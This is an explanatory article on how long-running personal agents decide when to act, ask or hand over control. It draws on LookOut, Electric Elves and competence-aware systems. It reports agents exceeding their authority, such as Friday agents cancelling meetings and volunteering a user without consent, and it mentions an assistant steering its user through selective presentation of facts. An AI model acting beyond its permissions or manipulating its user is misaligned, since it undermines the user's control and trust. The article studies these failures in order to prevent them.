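# Robust and trustworthy autonomy for agents that work with a person for months

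## What does it mean for an agent to share an activity with a person for months?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. Many agents do one job and stop, such as a program that finds and books a flight or a robot arm that packs a box. Others keep working with the same person. For example, a care robot helps someone out of bed every morning, a coding agent works on one programmer's project for a season, or a digital assistant manages one person's appointments. Researchers call this kind of shared work joint activity. It is long-duration joint activity when it lasts for weeks or months and what each side does depends on the other.

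The subject draws on several older fields. Human-factors researchers studied how pilots work with autopilots, roboticists studied how operators share control with remote vehicles, and linguists studied how two people keep a conversation going. Large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read instructions, write and operate other software) have since made such agents available to ordinary people. These people also have to decide how much to leave to the machine, which is harder over six months than over an afternoon.

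### The six-month assistant

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a personal assistant built on a language model, with access to its user's calendar, email and other digital services. The paper is part of a report by the research community around AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. The user asks the assistant to organise a busy week of work, family and personal plans. The user has stated some wishes, and the assistant has to infer the rest from earlier weeks.

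The scenario is an illustration and not an experiment, but it packs five challenges into one ordinary request:

- **Understanding people.** The assistant has to tell a lasting preference from a temporary constraint and recognise when it needs to ask.
- **Managing authority and commitments.** It may be fine to move a routine appointment and quite wrong to cancel an important meeting. An assistant that asks about both is a nuisance.
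- **Conveying disagreements and explanations.** Other people want other things from the same week, and the assistant has to negotiate with them, decide what private information to disclose, and sometimes tell its own user that a plan won't work.
- **Strategic influence and deception.** An outsider may misstate their constraints to get a better slot. The assistant may also steer its user by presenting facts selectively.
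- **Bidirectional learning.** The assistant learns from corrections while the user learns when to rely on it and when to step in.

The six-month assistant is the same assistant with permission to make purchases, working for one person for six months. In that time it orders groceries and birthday presents, renews subscriptions, answers routine messages and moves meetings, thousands of times in all.

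### What makes an activity joint

The theory of joint activity began with the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, gave the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet, who have to play the same piece and adjust to each other's tempo and loudness as they go. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. For an activity to be joint, they wrote, the parties must intend to work together and their work must be interdependent. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together have worked in parallel rather than jointly. The definition covers activities of any length, from buying something in a shop, which takes a minute or two, to writing a paper together, which can take years.

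Coordination then has three requirements. The parties must be mutually predictable, so that each can plan around the other's actions. They need common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. And each must be able to redirect the other when conditions or priorities change. All three depend on what Klein and his co-authors call the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to cooperate, to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out. They illustrate it with a driver, Bob, who follows Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If Alice has never confirmed that she is leading him, Bob may decide she is lost when she turns into a side street. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off.

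Common ground is the part of a shared activity that grows most over months. It includes what both sides brought to the work, what has happened since, and the work's current state. It also allows shorthand, so a user who has worked with the six-month assistant since January can write "book the usual for Friday" instead of four sentences. The shorthand is safe only while both sides still mean the same thing by "the usual", which is why Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a continuing process of checking and repair.

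Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, doubted that any automation then in sight could enter fully into a Basic Compact. Language models have since made conversation with machines far easier, although Mirsky and colleagues caution that fluent interaction does not establish shared understanding. Two of the older observations still apply. The first is that an autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, so the pilots take over late and unprepared. The second is that the more an agent adapts to its user, the harder its behaviour may become to predict, and the user may then hesitate to adapt in return. This tension remains for a six-month assistant because its builders want it to adapt.

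### Two senses of autonomy, and a scale

People use "autonomy" for two things. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control while doing it. *Autonomy Reconsidered* reports a similar pair, capability and the relationship to a human partner, in many published definitions. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. An assistant that writes excellent refund requests but needs approval to send them has high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness. The reverse is true of an assistant that can buy shoes with its user's credit card without asking but doesn't know the user's size.

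Adjustable autonomy means that the person or the agent can raise or lower the agent's independence during operation, as when the user switches on a rule that every purchase above £50 needs approval. Adaptive autonomy is the narrower case in which the agent itself makes the change, based on experience and circumstances, as when an assistant stops asking about groceries after thirty approvals in a row. These terms are used loosely in the literature, and Johnson and colleagues put adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and adaptive automation under one label.

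The best-known way to grade autonomy is a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work in the 1970s on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale runs from the person making every decision and taking every action to the machine deciding and acting alone, ignoring the person. At the levels in between, the machine suggests actions, acts only with the person's approval, or acts unless the person vetoes it.

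The scale is useful for a single decision but quickly becomes awkward to apply beyond that. Mirsky and colleagues note that authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. The six-month assistant might read all the mail unasked, propose replies and send none, which puts it at three levels at once. Authority also differs by task. The same assistant may be free to order groceries but have no authority over banking. The scale also measures only how self-directed the agent is, not whether it is competent at the level someone has set. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing human-machine teams, mainly because they leave out how team members depend on one another.

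### Why independence alone does not make a better partner

The Coactive Design approach centres on this mutual dependence. A second paper titled *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies, and these relationships tend to create new dependencies. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around, and the dog relies on the person for direction about where to go, which it didn't need before they began to walk together. Similarly, once a user delegates their calendar to an assistant, they have to tell it about plans they used to keep in their head.

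Interdependence is hard when the work cannot proceed without it, and soft when the work could go on but goes better with help. A colleague who says "I'm running late" or "it has started to rain" is helping in this soft way. In a small pilot with twelve people and no agents, Johnson and colleagues had teams fetch coloured blocks in a simulated building. Roughly 60% of the players' communication was updates on their progress or on what they had seen. Nobody strictly needed those messages to finish, so an agent designed only for independence would send none of them.

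To support such relationships, an agent needs observability (others can see its relevant status, and it can read theirs), predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues say that too much information can be as bad as too little, so the designer's job is to provide enough of each for the relationships that matter rather than as much as possible.

The same group tested the argument in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012). In the experiment, 24 students played the block game with a software agent at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student ordered every move. At the second-highest, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour, and at the highest, the agent ran the whole task by itself. Neither player could see the other. The experimenters programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to report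 only that it had completed a task.

With each increase in autonomy, the students found the agent less of a burden but harder to follow. Coordination suffered at the highest level, where the agent blocked doorways far more often, both players ended up holding the same colour, and five of the ten lost blocks went missing. 63% of the students said the team at the second-highest level had performed best, and 17% chose the team at the highest level.

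The evidence on speed is much weaker. The differences in completion time were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). For 83% of the students the highest level was not the fastest, but with four levels chance alone would give 75%. The experimenters had also deliberately left out support for coordination. The results are therefore not a general case against autonomy, and a short game with students is limited evidence about months of daily life. The experiment does show that a flawless agent can still be a poor partner if the person can't tell what it is doing. An assistant that has worked with someone for six months has the same defect if it correctly rearranges their Thursday schedule without telling them while they are rearranging it by phone.

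### Robustness, trust and reliance

An agent is robust if it still does acceptable work when conditions differ from those its builders expected. For the assistant, such conditions include an ambiguous message, a redesigned shop website, or a week when the user is ill and doesn't reply.

Trust is a person's willingness to leave something to an agent even though a mistake would do harm. How trustworthy the agent is depends on whether it is competent at the task, stays within the limits the person has set, and gives an honest account of what it did and how sure it was. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can trust an untrustworthy agent or waste hours double-checking a trustworthy one.

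The sensible aim is therefore appropriate reliance: relying on the agent where it is reliable and checking or overriding it where it is not. Mirsky and colleagues make this the design objective for trust, rather than maximum acceptance. They add that language models complicate it, because an agent can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it has shown competence. Those signals are at least some evidence of skill or goodwill in a human assistant, but a user who reads them the same way in software will misjudge it.

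### States, features, policies and expected utility

Much of the research on when an agent should act uses a few terms from decision theory. Suppose a client writes to ask for a call at six on Thursday, when the calendar shows "gym".

The state is the situation as it bears on the decision: the message, the sender, the calendar, the time left to reply. A feature is a measurable property of that situation that the agent can use to predict what the person wants, such as whether the sender is a client or how often the user has skipped the gym for work. A policy is the rule that gives an action for every state. (Klein, Woods and colleagues use "policy" in another sense, for an explicit limit that people place on an agent, such as a spending cap.)

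Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the state and the action] × [utility of the outcome]

This example uses invented figures and measures utility in minutes of the user's time. Accepting the call saves 5 minutes if the user is content with that, but if not, sorting out the problem takes 60. With a 95% chance that the user is content, accepting saves an expected 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 60 = 1.75 minutes. Asking takes 1 minute and then leads to the right result, so it saves 5 − 1 = 4 minutes, and the assistant should ask. At 99%, accepting saves an expected 4.35 minutes, so the assistant should accept without asking. The break-even point is about 98.5%.

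The calculation omits some factors, such as the harm caused by waiting for an answer, which models of transfer of control (passing the right to make a decision from agent to person or back) include. It also treats the 95% as known. In practice the assistant has to estimate that figure from its record of the user, and over six months much of the difficulty lies in that record.

### What duration adds

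Over months, a user's life can change: people get new jobs, have children, give up meat or fall out with friends. Some changes last and others are over in a week, and at first they can look identical. One cancelled gym session may be due to a cold or may be the end of a habit. The assistant's model of the user can also become outdated, because its persistent memory, the information it stores and reuses across sessions, describes the user as of the day of each entry. Mirsky and colleagues want such a model to represent what supports each inference and whether it is still current. If an assistant records in February that its user "prefers early meetings", with no date or reason, the entry gives it no way to judge in June whether the preference still holds.

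The agent changes as well. Its memory fills up, its provider replaces the underlying language model, and the shopping and calendar software it uses changes. The result can be drift, a gradual change that nobody decided on, either in the agent's behaviour or in how well its model of the person fits them. When a user has spent months learning what the agent will do, drift removes some of the mutual predictability that joint activity needs.

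The user's habits also change. After two hundred correct bookings, most people will probably read the next confirmation less carefully than the first. That is reasonable if the assistant is still as reliable as it was, but risky if an update has changed it. Skills can fade too, and someone who has not planned a week unaided for months may be slow at it when the assistant fails. Mirsky and colleagues warn that success at the immediate task can conceal excessive dependence, and they include skill retention among the things long-term evaluations should measure. The direct evidence they cite is thin. A longitudinal study found an association between heavier voluntary chatbot use and greater dependence, but did not establish that the conditions the researchers assigned caused the dependence. Meaningful human control, in which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and a person can understand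 and answer for its actions, becomes hard to sustain if the user's checking and skills both decline.

A small risk per action adds up over months. Suppose the assistant takes 20 actions a day and makes a serious mistake in one action out of a thousand. The chance of at least one serious mistake is about 13% over a week. Over 180 days, or 3,600 actions, it is 1 − 0.999^3600, or roughly 97%, and the expected number of serious mistakes is between three and four. Even an assistant ten times as reliable has about a 30% chance of making at least one over the same period.

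This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but for an assistant with a memory they often won't be. One wrong entry, such as "the sister's birthday is in May", can cause errors in every later action that relies on it. At the same average error rate, this clustering makes six months without a mistake more likely than the formula suggests, but it also makes the bad cases worse, because the same mistake recurs until someone corrects the entry.

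## When should the agent act, ask or hand over control?

Like a human secretary, a software assistant has to decide whether to deal with something alone, check with the user first or leave it for the user. Researchers worked out rules for this decision in two calendar assistants from around 2000. LookOut, at Microsoft, had to judge whether its user wanted help at all. Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California, also had to cope with users who didn't answer.

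### A threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how an agent can choose between acting and keeping out of the way when it is unsure what the user wants. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message such as "lunch on Tuesday?", LookOut could find the date, open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment. This is useful if the user wants an appointment, but annoying if they are still reading.

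Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, given the evidence in the message. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the agent either acts or does nothing. If u is the utility of each outcome, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

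Call B the benefit of help that the user wants, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Call C the cost of help that the user doesn't want, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Subtracting the second line from the first gives pB − (1 − p)C, so acting is the better choice whenever p is above the threshold

p* = C / (B + C)

As an invented example, suppose a correct draft appointment saves the user three minutes and an unwanted one takes six minutes to notice and undo. Then p* is 6/9, so the agent should act only if it is at least two-thirds sure.

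Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and the agent does the right thing afterwards. Asking is worth 3p − 1 minutes, acting is worth 9p − 6, and doing nothing is worth zero. The agent should do nothing when p is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 5/6, and act when it is above 5/6. The range for asking narrows as questions become more burdensome, and it disappears at two minutes a question. An assistant whose user hates interruptions should then act in some cases where it would otherwise ask, and do nothing in others.

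The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. When the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted window does more harm, so C and p* both rise. When the user is in a hurry, going without help they want does more harm, so B rises and p* falls.

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The classifier could keep learning from whether the user went to the calendar after reading a message. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut delayed its offer until the user had probably finished reading, so it waited longer for longer messages. When it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week, because a vague but correct suggestion is easier to use than a precise one the user has to undo.

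If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That did little harm, since no one else was waiting for the answer. Dropping a question about a meeting could do more harm, because other people may already be in the room.

### Electric Elves and its four failures

In June 2000 a research group at the Information Sciences Institute began running personal agents around the clock for its own members. The group named the system Electric Elves and each personal agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002), in *Electric Elves*, describe about 15 agents, including nine that each represented one person. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, later counted almost a dozen personal agents that ran for seven months.

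Each Friday agent tracked its user's location through their calendar, computer activity and a GPS receiver attached to a handheld device. If the user looked likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask them whether to delay it, cancel it or let it go ahead without them, then pass the answer to the other attendees' agents. It could also volunteer its user to give a research presentation, and it frequently ordered lunch.

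The first version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user both what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of branching tests. Friday used one tree to choose the action and the other to determine whether it or the user should decide.

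Early tests were promising, but a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait for that user indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The builders therefore added a time limit. After five minutes without a reply, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but when the system went into continuous use it produced some dramatic mistakes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article that dates from 2002, list four:

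- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had overgeneralised from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The time limit had run out and forced Friday to choose, and it chose wrongly.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
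- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had asked him first, but when the time limit expired it followed a rule that it had wrongly generalised from a few cases.

The time limit contributed to both the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. Each time, Friday asked the user because its second tree had marked the decision as the user's. After five minutes without a reply, Friday acted on the first tree's decision, though the silence didn't make that decision any more likely to be right. The other two failures happened because the trees left out the harm a mistake could do and the effect of repeated delays. Friday therefore gave cancelling on a director no more weight than cancelling a coffee, and treated the forty-ninth short delay as being as reasonable as the first.

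Scerri and colleagues concede that the trees might in theory have learned to balance all this, but only from a very large amount of data. Some of that data would have had to come from more mistakes like these.

### Planning for silence

To fix this, they replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a strategy, which is a sequence of steps. Each step either passes the decision to someone or allows more time for it. H means handing the decision to the human, A means letting the agent decide, and D means changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing the meeting. H(5)A is therefore "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide", which is what the failed version did whenever it asked. HDA is "ask, postpone if there is no answer, and decide only if the user still hasn't replied". The agent has to plan the whole sequence in advance because the value of asking now depends on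 what it can still do later if nobody replies.

Four elements determine what a strategy is worth:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, which combines how likely that party is to be right with how much a mistake would cost;
- the probability that the party will respond by a given time;
- the cost of leaving the decision unmade, which grows as other people wait;
- the cost of changing the schedule, and how much time the change buys.

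LookOut's rule covers decision quality and leaves the other three out. To combine all four, take every moment at which a decision might arrive, work out what it would be worth at that moment, and weight it by the probability of its arriving then:

EU(strategy) = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the quality of that decision, and W(t) is the waiting cost up to that point. For "ask for T minutes, then act", the integral splits into two parts:

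EU = ∫ from 0 to T of P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Postponing the meeting immediately adds a fixed penalty. The penalty for waiting then grows as if the clock had been set back by the length of the delay.

Suppose the six-month assistant's user is due on a call with three clients and hasn't joined. The assistant has to tell the clients whether to start, wait or rebook. The user's decision is worth 20 and the assistant's is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 1 from the outcome's value, up to a maximum of 30. The chance that the user is reachable is 0.7, and if so, the time they take to answer follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes. All these figures are invented.

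If the assistant acts at once, it gets 4. If it leaves the decision to the user, it gets about 20 − 5 = 15 when the user is reachable and −30 when they aren't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 30, or about 1.5. If it asks and waits up to five minutes, the chance of an answer is 0.7 × (1 − 1/e), or about 44%. Those answers take about two minutes on average, so each yields about 17.9. In the other 56% of cases, the assistant acts after five minutes and gets 4 − 5 = −1. The expected value of asking first is therefore about 7.4.

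| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 |
| Leave it to the user and wait | 1.5 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then act | 7.4 |
| Ask, wait 8 minutes, then act | 7.7 |
| Postpone the call by 15 minutes at a cost of 3, ask meanwhile, then act | 11.6 |

Eight minutes is close to the best time limit for these figures, and anything from five to ten gives nearly the same result. The assistant should stop waiting at some point because silence is evidence that the user is unreachable. When it sends the question, the user is probably reachable, but after eight quiet minutes the chance is just under a third. If the user were certain to be reachable, the assistant should keep waiting, and the expected value would be 15. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the user if the chance of an answer in the next minute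 stays constant and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate. The agent should take the decision back if the expected loss from further waiting comes to exceed the advantage of the user's judgment over its own.

Postponing gives the best result in the table because it lets the clients do something else while the assistant tries to reach its user. It stops being worthwhile if the penalty for inconveniencing the clients is more than about 7. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time is most valuable when the user has a moderate chance of replying. It isn't needed if the user is about to answer anyway, and it doesn't help if the user can't be reached.

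No single strategy is best everywhere. In a test on randomly generated cases, with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers and varying response times and harm from waiting, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually enough to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to ask briefly and then act. Strategies with more transfers were best between these extremes.

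### How Friday chose a strategy

The group put this into practice with a Markov decision process, which models decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds, for each state, the action with the highest expected total reward over the current and later steps.

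Friday's model had 2,800 states for a single meeting. Each state recorded who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, how long remained before the meeting and whether anyone had already moved it. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. The reward included the value of the user's own answer and of the meeting, with extra if the user attended. Penalties were subtracted for moving the meeting, keeping people waiting and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a mobile phone than for a box on the screen. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, to prevent another series of fifty delays.

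Location mattered because it changed the chance of a prompt reply. A user took about five minutes on average to answer at their own computer and about an hour on a handheld device. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one resulting policy. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the starting time it waits, and if the user still hasn't arrived five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. If the user arrives at any point, Friday looks up the action for the new state instead of following a fixed sequence.

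The group chose its weekly presenter by auction, with each user's Friday agent bidding on their behalf, and either the human team leader or an agent had to decide when to close the bidding. These decisions were similar enough that three lines of code could replace the full decision process. The code gave the team leader some time to decide, then let the agent decide. On records of three real auctions, the full process closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the three lines of code closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

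### What happened in use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. In the auctions that Scerri and colleagues report, agents chose five of the seven presenters. A person chose the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a first-time guest's visit. Group members sent each other very few emails about delays.

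After the switch from decision trees, none of the four serious mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were typically small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. But users disliked having their location posted continuously on a web page, and they worried about the card numbers that Friday used to buy lunch. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

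This is good evidence that the approach can work for months in a real office, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because several of the users had built the system and knew how to interpret its behaviour, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Scerri and colleagues also say that users' feedback was too subjective to show whether decisions were optimal.

Their calculations explain why the time limit had failed. Asking, waiting five minutes and then acting works well when the user's judgment is about as good as Friday's, but very badly when the user's judgment is ten times better. The first version used the same rule in both cases. Some of their other figures need caution. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, they put the value of waiting indefinitely at about −2 × 10¹⁷, against 14.6 for acting alone. That greatly overstates the damage a late arrival can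 do, because they assume that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. The figure supports little more than the conclusion that the agent shouldn't wait indefinitely.

In further experiments, the researchers varied one factor at a time and counted the states in which Friday would ask the user. As the penalty for moving a meeting rose, this number rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday could decide for itself because errors hardly mattered. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone. A similar peak appeared when they varied the value placed on colleagues' time. When that value was very high, Friday asked less because it could no longer wait for a reply.

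The model also fits some evidence from remotely operated robots. Goodrich, Olsen and others tested robots under four control systems, from full manual control to full autonomy, and measured how performance fell as the operator neglected the robot. The more autonomous robots coped better with neglect. Scerri and colleagues described the four systems as strategies, treated neglect as a low chance that the operator would respond, and got curves of the same general shape. They already knew the results, so the match is a consistency check rather than a prediction.

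### Rules that users set themselves

After using their Fridays for a while, people wanted some guarantees. They knew things about themselves that the designers didn't, such as that they would always answer a question if they were in their office at the time of a meeting. Few people could express this knowledge as probabilities and rewards, and an agent might need a great many interactions to learn it. The group therefore let users state constraints directly.

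A constraint could forbid or require a state or an action. Some users forbade their agents to move any meeting to lunchtime. Another constraint stopped Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if Friday had already told colleagues whether the user would attend, which in effect forced it to ask.

To forbid an outcome, an agent must also rule out earlier actions that could lead to it. Suppose the six-month assistant must never agree to anything on a Sunday. If it offers a client "any day this week", the client may choose Sunday, so the offer must be forbidden too. Friday's planner worked backwards from forbidden states and removed every action that had some chance of leading to one. Among the remaining plans, it preferred those that met more of the user's requirements, and then those with higher expected utility. A large enough benefit could therefore never outweigh a prohibition,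 whereas it could if breaking the rule only lowered a plan's expected utility.

Ten constraints collected from all the users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version used for this test. They cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5 and made planning 28% faster. No user was willing or able to supply all ten, so Friday still had to make many choices itself.

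Scerri and colleagues prove that the planner identifies exactly the situations from which the agent will never break a prohibition. But the proof applies only to the model. If the model has no entry for religious holidays, a user can't forbid meetings on them, and if it wrongly treats an event as impossible, the planner won't guard against it. Mirsky and colleagues want to extend such constraints to an agent's tools, resources and scope of work, where gaps in the model are likely to be much harder to find.

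### Unknown costs and unprepared users

The calculations take the costs and probabilities as given. In Electric Elves, the designers chose most of them. Small errors did little harm near the values they chose, but elsewhere in the range a slight change altered the policy a great deal. In the client call example, asking the user and waiting five minutes for a reply beats acting at once as long as the user is reachable at least 42% of the time. Someone who was reachable 70% of the time in January may start a hospital job in April and fall well below 42%. An assistant that still uses the January figure will then keep three clients waiting needlessly.

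Scerri and colleagues also assumed that a user who replies will give the correct answer. In their model, a user who asked Friday for a 15-minute delay would always arrive on time for the new start. But people often answer from a phone with only some of the relevant facts. In the same example, if the user's decision is worth 10 instead of 20 because they haven't seen the clients' latest email, asking and waiting five minutes is worth only 2.9, less than the 4 from acting at once. Mirsky and colleagues argue more generally that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The agent can supply some of the context when it asks. "The clients can stay until 3:30 and have a new price to discuss. Start without you, wait or rebook?" is a better question than "Approve reschedule?" and is worth the time it takes to write.

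A third simplification is that the model treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which hands over many decisions at once is less likely to get a quick answer to any of them. If the assistant sends twelve questions before breakfast, the user is less likely to respond to the twelfth than to the first. Repeated requests also burden the user and may change how carefully they read them. An agent should therefore account for the attention each question uses up, and hold back a minor question about groceries if it expects to need an answer about a client soon.

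Their model also hands over each decision as a whole, and they list reversible actions as future work. Reversible actions matter a good deal for a personal assistant, because many things that once needed a decision in advance, such as accepting an invitation or putting an item in a basket, are easy to undo for an hour or a day. If the assistant acts, reports what it did and offers to reverse it, a mistake does less harm, so it can act with less certainty, and the user can reply when it suits them. This doesn't work for a message that someone has already read.

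### What changes with language models

Mirsky and colleagues propose transfer-of-control strategies to govern the choices of agents that have more options than Friday had. Such an agent can act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, sometimes while earlier actions are still under way. Its model would also have to cover whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do, and the possibility that a tool will fail or do something unexpected.

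A language model can read a vague request, suggest what it might mean and write a sensible question, all of which LookOut's designers had to build by hand for one narrow task. But Horvitz's rule also needs an accurate probability. Mirsky and colleagues point to research on metacognition (people's judgment of their own thinking), which separates how confident someone sounds from how well they can tell their correct judgments from their mistaken ones. A fluent agent can still be poor at recognizing which of its judgments are mistaken.

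The draft appointment above, where the agent should act when it is more than 5/6 sure, shows how that weakness can waste the user's time. Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence in cases where it is right 70% of the time. It will act, saving the user 0.3 minutes on average. If it had known the true figure, it would have asked and saved 1.1 minutes. If undoing a mistake takes an hour instead of six minutes, the threshold for acting rises to about 98%. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will still act, and the user will lose about 16 minutes on average. A threshold should therefore be based on the agent's past success rates on similar requests, which take time to collect.

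Language-model agents also ask for different reasons, either to clarify what the user wants or to get permission to act. If the user writes "book the usual for Friday", the assistant may need to ask whether that means the restaurant or the squash court, but enough evidence from past Fridays can make the question unnecessary. Such evidence cannot replace permission, because the assistant may be 99% sure which flight its user wants and still not be allowed to spend £400 on it. An assistant that uses one confidence threshold for both kinds of question will eventually buy a ticket that the user wanted but had not authorised.

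## How can an agent learn how much autonomy it should have?

The designers of Electric Elves chose most of its costs and probabilities by hand, for colleagues they knew. An assistant for strangers has to learn from experience how much each person will let it do. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for robots and self-driving cars. At every step, a competence-aware system chooses both an action and a level of human involvement. It learns which level to use from the help people give it anyway, such as approving a request or grabbing the steering wheel.

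### Three models in one plan

The system plans with three models. The domain model describes the task as a Markov decision process, like Friday's but with a cost for each action instead of a reward. The aim is to reach a goal from a starting state at the lowest expected total cost, as when a robot carries a parcel across a campus.

The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and the penalty for using each one. Its autonomy profile sets the permitted levels for every combination of state and action. Some of these limits are fixed, such as a law against self-driving near a school. The system can loosen others as it gains experience.

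The human feedback model covers the signals a person can give, how likely each signal is in each situation, and how much effort each kind of help takes. It also predicts what the person would do after taking control. The system starts without these probabilities and estimates them from its record of the person's responses.

Basich and colleagues use four levels and four signals: approval, disapproval, override and no feedback. Each level has its own equation for the probability that the next state will be s′:

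| Level | What the person does | Probability of next state s′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Carries out the action | τ(s′) |
| 1, prior approval | Approves or refuses beforehand | λ(approval) × T(s′) + λ(disapproval) × [s′ = s] |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can take over | λ(no feedback) × T(s′) + λ(override) × τ(s′) |
| 3, unsupervised | Nothing | T(s′) |

T(s′) is the probability that the agent's own action leads to s′, and τ(s′) is the probability that the person's action does. λ is the probability of a signal. The bracket equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise, so a refused request leaves the agent where it was.

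Suppose the six-month assistant wants to move a team meeting, which would take the user six minutes by hand. An approval request takes the user one minute, and a user who refuses then moves the meeting by hand. If the user approves nine requests in ten, asking takes 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 minutes on average, much less than the six minutes by hand. If the user approves only one in ten, asking takes 6.4 minutes, and the assistant should leave the meeting to the user. Supervision might take two minutes of watching, plus six whenever the user takes over. With one override in ten, it takes 2.6 minutes on average, which is more than the 1.6 minutes for asking, even though supervision is the higher level of autonomy.

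In this theory, competence is the least costly level of autonomy for an action in a given situation, based on how the person actually responds. It is usually the highest level the person will allow, but not always, as the meeting example shows. A system that uses this level in every state is called level-optimal.

### Permission to try a new level

An agent can't learn how a person responds to a level of autonomy it has never used. Systems that learn by trial and error often try things at random, which would be reckless with a car or a bank account, so Basich and colleagues introduced gated exploration. From time to time the system considers a neighbouring level, favouring levels that it expects to be efficient. If the profile doesn't yet permit that level, the system has to ask the person, and it adds the level to the profile only if the person says yes.

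*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that may overtake a parked lorry only with supervision or more help. The car learns that its driver hardly ever takes control in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised only in those conditions. A personal assistant could similarly ask to handle team meetings, but not client meetings, unsupervised.

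The 2022 article also proves that if the starting profile contains only levels the person would allow, gated exploration never adds one they wouldn't, because every addition needs their consent. The result doesn't guarantee safety, since a person can consent to a level at which the agent does harm.

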